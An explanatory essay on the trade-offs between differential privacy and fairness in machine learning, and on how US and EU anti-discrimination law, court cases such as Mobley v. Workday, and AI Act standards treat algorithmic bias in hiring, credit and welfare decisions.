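Removing names from a data set does not always protect the people in it, since an outsider can sometimes infer from a trained model whether it learned from a particular person's record. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding randomness. An algorithm *M* is differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set of results *S*,

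P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + *δ*.

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. Differential privacy is called pure when *δ* is zero and approximate when *δ* is a small positive number.

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy can make exactly equal error rates impossible. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof. The proof relied on a fair model becoming unfair when the population changed, but the model accepted every good applicant from both groups in the new population, so it still met their fairness criterion. Agarwal repaired the result and extended it to approximately equal rates.

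The repaired proof starts with an algorithm that has some chance of producing a given model from one set of records. Pure differential privacy requires that the algorithm can still produce that model after one record changes, since e<sup>*ε*</sup> times zero is zero. Changing records one at a time can turn any data set into any other of the same size, so the algorithm must be able to produce the model from every data set of that size. If the algorithm guarantees fairness, the model must therefore be fair in every possible population.

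No useful lending model can accept good borrowers from two groups at the same rate in every possible population. Suppose a model refuses one kind of applicant from group A and accepts one kind from group B. If the population contains only these two kinds, and a few of each would repay, the model refuses every good borrower in A and accepts every good borrower in B. A model can rule out this outcome only by giving everyone the same answer.

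The theorem demands a great deal: pure privacy, fairness without any chance of failure, and no assumptions about the population. Relaxing these demands removes the impossibility:

- Cummings and colleagues themselves give an algorithm that is private, accurate and approximately fair with high probability.
- *Differentially Private Fair Learning* combines approximate differential privacy with equalized odds. One of its two algorithms needs to know people's groups when it makes decisions, and the other does not.
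- *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) notes that practitioners rarely use pure differential privacy.

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, call the cases in which privacy and fairness are incompatible unrealistic. They prove an upper bound, for a class of relatively simple models, on the difference in fairness between a private model and its non-private counterpart. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of records, so ten times as many records cut it to about a tenth. A small difference does not make either model fair, because the non-private one may already treat groups unequally.

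The conflict also depends on what fairness means. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines fairness as giving similar people similar chances of each outcome. Differential privacy is a special case of this idea, with similar data sets in place of similar people.

### Privacy noise and small groups

Training with differential privacy can harm small groups even when a theorem allows both privacy and fairness. A neural network normally learns by making many small corrections, each based on a batch of examples. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence a correction, then adds random noise.

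Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Accuracy on 8s was 97 percent without private training and 77 percent with it. For the digit 2, which remained common, accuracy fell only from 99 to 98 percent. A batch of 256 pictures contained two or three 8s, which produced large corrections because the model still recognized them poorly. The limit on influence reduced those corrections most, and the noise obscured much of what remained. With the limit but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93 percent. In other tests, private training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, both of which were rare in the training data.

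Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that private training increased the difference between groups on some data sets and measures but not others. They also tested the suggestion that private training harms fairness because engineers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Choosing settings for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but did not reliably remove the harm. Each round of tuning also leaks some private information.

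Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* that, for simple artificial data, noise can even reduce a gap between groups. They score how easily a model can tell people with the outcome from people without it. In one case, the scores are about 11.5 for one group and 0.4 for the other. Moderate noise lowers the first to about 0.7 and leaves the second at about 0.4. The groups become more equal because predictions get much worse for the group that had been easy to predict, while those for the other group do not improve.

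Published counts have a similar problem, because an error of five people hardly matters in a group of 2,000 but is a quarter of a group of 20. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) reports that when the US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to its counts, the recorded population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people fell by an average of 34 percent. An auditor who used such counts could misjudge whether a programme reaches those communities.

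### Ways to test with less exposure

An institution can ask people to state their group voluntarily. Chen and colleagues note that American lenders may do this for compliance checks if the answer cannot affect the application. This respects people's choice, but those who answer may not be representative of their group. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants from a group, and half of the approved applicants answer but only a tenth of the refused ones do. The approval rate among those who answer is 68 percent, although the true rate is 30 percent. Consent is also doubtful when someone depends on the institution for a benefit or a job.

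Asking only a random sample spares most people the question, but gives less precise results. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, a group that makes up 5 percent of them has about 50 members. If half of those are approved, the margin of error for the group's approval rate is about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take a sample of nearly 7,700. Sampling more heavily from the small group would require fewer people overall, but the institution would first have to know who belongs to it.

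A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, can match an institution's decisions with group data that it already holds and return only totals, so the institution never sees anyone's ethnicity. The office holds both kinds of record for a time, so it needs legal authority and good security. It must also withhold or blur totals that cover only a few people. But a company that collects ethnic data itself under the exception in Article 4a may not give another party access to them, so an outside auditor may have to rely on the company's own calculations, as reporters did in Amsterdam.

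Encrypted computation can avoid giving anyone the complete data. Each applicant's phone records membership of group B as 1 and non-membership as 0, then splits that number into two random-looking parts. For a member, it might send 5,812 to the lender and −5,811 to an auditor. The lender and the auditor each add up their numbers for the approved applicants, and the two totals sum to the number of approved applicants from B. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so neither part reveals anything by itself. The protection fails if the lender and auditor pool their numbers, and neither can check whether an individual answered truthfully. In 2018 Chen and colleagues cited the lack of secure protocols for such tests as one reason auditors had to estimate race instead.

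### Whether institutions should hold the data

Some researchers think privacy rules protect discrimination by hiding it. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* argues that not collecting sensitive attributes supports discrimination in mortgage lending. American mortgage lenders must record race, so the argument applies better to car loans and credit cards. EU lawmakers accepted part of the argument when they called the detection and correction of bias "a substantial public interest".

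The opposing view is that a file of people's ethnicity, religion or health is dangerous whatever its original purpose. Thieves can steal it, and a later government can use it for another purpose. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, officials used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews for deportation. The institution that holds the data can also misuse it, as the Dutch tax office did with nationality in the childcare benefits scandal. Article 4a strengthens this objection because it allows organizations to collect sensitive data but does not require most of them to look for bias. People may therefore take on the risk without getting a fairer system in return.

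The danger is greatest when the office that makes decisions keeps a permanent list of names and groups. It is much smaller when an independent and secure statistics office holds the list and returns totals. The claim that the law obstructs testing has also been weaker in the EU since July 2026, although the ban on sharing data still hinders outside auditors. For many companies, the larger obstacle may now be self-interest, since a test that finds discrimination creates evidence that applicants and regulators can use against them.

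## Laws, rulings and standards: which criterion applies and who answers

Evidence from a fairness test matters in court only if it fits the comparison the law makes. None of the laws below names equalized odds, predictive parity or calibration as its standard, though different laws come close to different criteria. Lawmakers wrote many of them with human decisions in mind.

| Legal rule | What it compares | Closest statistical criterion |
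|---|---|---|
| American ban on disparate treatment | How an employer treated someone and how it would have treated the same person of another race or sex | A paired test |
| American ban on disparate impact, first step | The share of each group selected | Demographic parity, with a tolerance |
| American ban on disparate impact, employer's defence | Scores and later job performance | Accuracy, and sometimes calibration |
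| New York City's bias-audit law | The share of each group selected or scoring above the median | Demographic parity, with no pass mark |
| European ban on indirect discrimination | The burden on each group and the reason for it | Demographic parity, unless the gap has a good justification |
| European right against automated decisions | Nothing between groups | None |
| EU AI Act | Whatever the provider decides to measure | The provider's choice |

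### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main American law against job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It bans disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of one of these traits. A single applicant can win such a case whatever the group averages are, but generally has to prove intent, which is difficult if a model has merely learned to rely on a proxy for the trait.

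A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes three steps. The applicant first identifies a neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would have met the employer's needs with less impact but that the employer refused to adopt.

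For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 offered a rule of thumb that agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In 2003, for example, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant. Of the 43 white candidates, 25 passed (58 percent), as did 6 of the 19 Black candidates (32 percent). The Black candidates' pass rate was 54 percent of the white candidates' rate, so the exam failed the rule. At least nine Black candidates would have had to pass for the exam to meet it.

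The rule compares only selection rates, so it can miss large differences in rejection rates. If an employer rejects 10 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white ones, the selection rates are 90 and 95 percent, and the employer passes easily. The ratio is also unstable when there are few applicants, so the guidelines instructed agencies to consider statistical significance as well.

A perfect system can fail the four-fifths rule, just as it can fail demographic parity. Napolitano imagines a tool that screens CVs from 100 applicants in each of two groups, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second are qualified. If the tool recommended exactly those 70 people, the second group's selection rate would be 40 percent of the first's. To meet the rule, the employer could recommend 40 people from the second group, at least 20 of them unqualified, or only 25 from the first, passing over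 half of that group's qualified applicants. However, failing the rule is not illegal in itself, and an employer with a perfect tool would have an excellent defence at the second step.

### Why correcting by group can be unlawful

An employer that finds a gap could set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. Cruz and Hardt found no better way to equalize error rates, but doing this in American hiring is probably illegal. Since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have not settled whether every AI score counts as a test. Even if a score is not a test, changing an applicant's result because of race could still be disparate treatment.

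New Haven tried a less direct remedy. Fearing a lawsuit from Black candidates, it threw out the results of the lieutenants' exam and a similar one for captains. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exams sued instead. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them by 5 votes to 4. The majority held that the city had acted because of race, and could justify this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The exam results failed the four-fifths rule, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative, and it lacked such evidence.

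The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to everyone. By analogy, a company building a hiring model can probably choose a better outcome to predict, as the makers of the American health score began to do, but cannot rescore applicants by race once it has seen the results.

This also limits the alternatives that an applicant can propose at the third step, because the employer must have been able to use them lawfully. Rodolfa and colleagues closed large gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but they used a separate threshold for each group, so an applicant could not propose their method.

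Criminal courts face a different rule. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that a government practice with unequal effects violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if officials intended to discriminate. The gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found would not be enough to prove intent.

Eric Loomis challenged the use of his COMPAS score on other grounds and lost in Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016. The court let judges consider such scores if they received written warnings about the limitations, and if the score did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also accepted that COMPAS takes sex into account because this makes the predictions more accurate. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in a 1978 pension case. Los Angeles had made female employees pay about 15 percent more than men into their pension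 fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Court held that charging individual women more because of it was sex discrimination. Calibrating predictions separately for men and women can therefore be acceptable in sentencing and illegal in employment.

### Federal enforcement and Mobley v. Workday

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already withdrawn its guidance on AI hiring tools in January. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

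The retreat changed less for AI cases than it might seem. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting a private plaintiff. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still bans disparate impact and applicants can still sue. But they are now unlikely to get much federal help, which is a serious disadvantage for someone who cannot see how a company screened them.

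The private case that the EEOC supported is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Title VII covers "any agent" of an employer, and she found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She wrote that distinguishing software from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

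Chang defends this reasoning against the objection that an agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it, whereas an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate. Chang answers that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers can switch features off, override a recommendation or end the contract. On this view, a company is an agent if it scores applicants but not if it only supplies a database. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. No court has yet ruled on whether its tools discriminate.

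The age claim has advanced furthest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join it, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, although two federal appeals courts have accepted it (HR Dive, 2026). She later let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

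On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These reports support Workday's point that a rejection does not prove the software caused it. But they cannot show whether the software made rejection more likely, because people join such a case when employers have turned them down.

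Better evidence would compare selection rates by age, with and without the software. Workday says the records it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. Another ruling in 2026 narrowed the plaintiffs' access to the company's own bias tests, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026). Lin will hear Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

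### Audits and notices in American cities and states

New York City tried to make employers produce this evidence before anyone sued. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, though it may then face a discrimination claim.

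If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This could miss a large disparity at an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent, because two groups can be equally likely to score above the median while one of them makes up nearly all of the top 5 percent. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the traits at issue in Mobley's case.

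Few employers seem to have published anything. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or steer human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

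The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city has rarely looked for violations. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The city had relied mainly on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make about a tool they have never heard of.

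Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required companies to assess the risks of AI used in employment, housing, health care and other areas, and to take reasonable steps to protect people from discrimination, according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*. It never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, as Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and in May the state replaced it with a law mainly about notice and review.

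The new law applies from 1 January 2027. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people these rights when a system has materially influenced a decision against them:

- Within 30 days, the organization must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language.
- They can have factual errors in their data corrected, but not scores, predictions or opinions.
- They can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

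This kind of review demands more than Kentucky's, where a judge could override a recommendation with two words. It may help an applicant whose record contains a mistake. But reviewing cases one at a time will not reveal that a model rejects one group twice as often as another. The 2024 law would have pushed companies to look for such disparities.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation if it can still be cured, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general's office has said it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise of leniency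 is not binding, and therefore asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

California's new rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. They apply only when a company uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company can avoid them by assigning a person to the decision who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the decision. Colorado's law would still cover that company if the output affected the result.

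### The European right against automated decisions

Under European discrimination law, if a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, the organization must show that the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The law has no four-fifths rule for measuring that disadvantage. The Dutch student-grant agency could not justify its scoring rule, and Meta failed to refute the presumption of discrimination in the case about Facebook's job adverts.

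Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

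The word "solely" seemed to let a bank buy a credit score, have an employee approve whatever it implied, and say that a human had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and, in outline, how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

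The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision. Judge Lin's ruling on Workday addresses the same problem under a different law. Both rulings make it possible to hold the company that produced a score responsible, even though another organization acted on it.

A second ruling, from February 2025, concerns what a company must explain to the person it assesses. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how they had led to the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have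 changed the outcome might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

These rights would have helped the Dutch student who complained of discrimination and heard nothing for two years. But they do not entitle anyone to a comparison between groups. A customer could receive a complete and accurate explanation of her own score without learning that the company wrongly refuses people of her ethnicity twice as often as others. The rights also rely heavily on human involvement, which sometimes improved decisions in the trials of bail scores and sometimes did not.

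### The AI Act and its standards

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm before a system is used on anyone. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organizations that use these systems must assign competent overseers and monitor the results. A person seriously affected by an organization's decision can ask that organization to explain the system's role in the decision. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

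Some users must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer that screens CVs is exempt. Users covered by the duty must describe who is likely to suffer harm, how, and what they will do about it, and send the results to a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027.

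None of this specifies which criterion a provider must meet. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) summarizes a study of four EU laws. The study found that the AI Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but does not require it. The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle, but lawmakers dropped it. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical meaning of fairness to come from technical standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

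A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The first such standard, on quality management, was recognized in October 2026. The one on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment the same month. According to Napolitano, the draft states that providers cannot optimize every fairness metric at once. It requires them to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and to choose and justify a metric for each risk. They must also set their tolerances before testing and record everything in a "bias profile".

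Fixing the metric and tolerance before testing prevents a provider from trying several and reporting whichever looks best. Amsterdam's first welfare model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants by three measures and biased the other way by a fourth, so the city could have defended either conclusion by choosing its measure afterwards.

The draft also presumes that a system is unacceptable until testing shows otherwise. Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points in false positive rates. It tests the system on 200 people from each of two groups, none of whom had the outcome being predicted, and finds false positive rates of 20 and 22 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, so the system would pass a test that presumed it acceptable. But with so few people, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 10 points, so the provider has not shown that it is below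 5. If the provider found the same rates among 2,000 such people from each group, the plausible maximum would fall to about 4.5 points, and the system would pass.

The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. This is a weakness, because tests of output alone would have missed both the failure of Amsterdam's corrected model on live applications and the effect of staff choices at the Dutch student-grant agency.

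### Who chooses, who sees and who pays

There is a good case against writing a single metric into law, because base rates, the quality of records and the harm from each kind of error differ from one use to the next. A law that required equal selection rates everywhere would force some systems to make worse decisions. The American health score would have met a universal calibration requirement, because it was calibrated for spending.

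This is a reason for flexibility, but not for letting the provider choose. Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software. Workday cannot know the base rates or the cost of an error at each of them, and it has a commercial interest in choosing a metric its product already meets. An employer, a welfare office or the people they assess may know more about the context. Amsterdam's officials, for example, chose their own measure.

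The people who write the standards also have a large influence on these choices. They work in private standards organizations, where companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years and most campaign groups cannot. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that the process becomes more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Court of Justice had already held in 2024, in a case about toy safety, that recognized standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. Access to the drafts and objections would be more useful, however, because by the time the text is finished the committee has settled which metrics and tests a provider may use.

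Napolitano points out that the bias profile goes to regulators, and that people have no right to know in advance which metric a provider chose, what bias it found or how much it considered acceptable. Publishing a summary would let applicants, journalists and rival experts question the provider's choice while leaving the provider free to make it. The risk of lawsuits over a published gap would give providers a reason to reduce it, though they might also object to publication because of that risk.

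Napolitano's other main criticism is that most providers of high-risk systems in fields such as employment, credit, education and welfare check their own compliance, without an outside audit, and can even declare that a system is not high-risk. The objection to these declarations is weaker than it sounds, because the Act does not allow them for systems that profile people, as most tools that score applicants do. Regulators can also demand a provider's records. As for the lack of outside audits, New York's experience suggests that requiring them achieves little if nobody checks whether companies obtain them. Self-assessment with frequent inspections could work better than compulsory audits without inspections, but the EU's regulators have yet to show how often they will inspect.

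Responsibility for paying is also divided. A provider that breaks its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to the people harmed, who have to claim compensation under the GDPR or national discrimination law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to prove claims over harm from AI. In the United States, a job applicant who wins a discrimination claim can recover lost wages from the employer, and Mobley's case may decide whether software vendors have to pay as well. Colorado's new law sets out how courts divide fault between the developer and the user in such cases. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.
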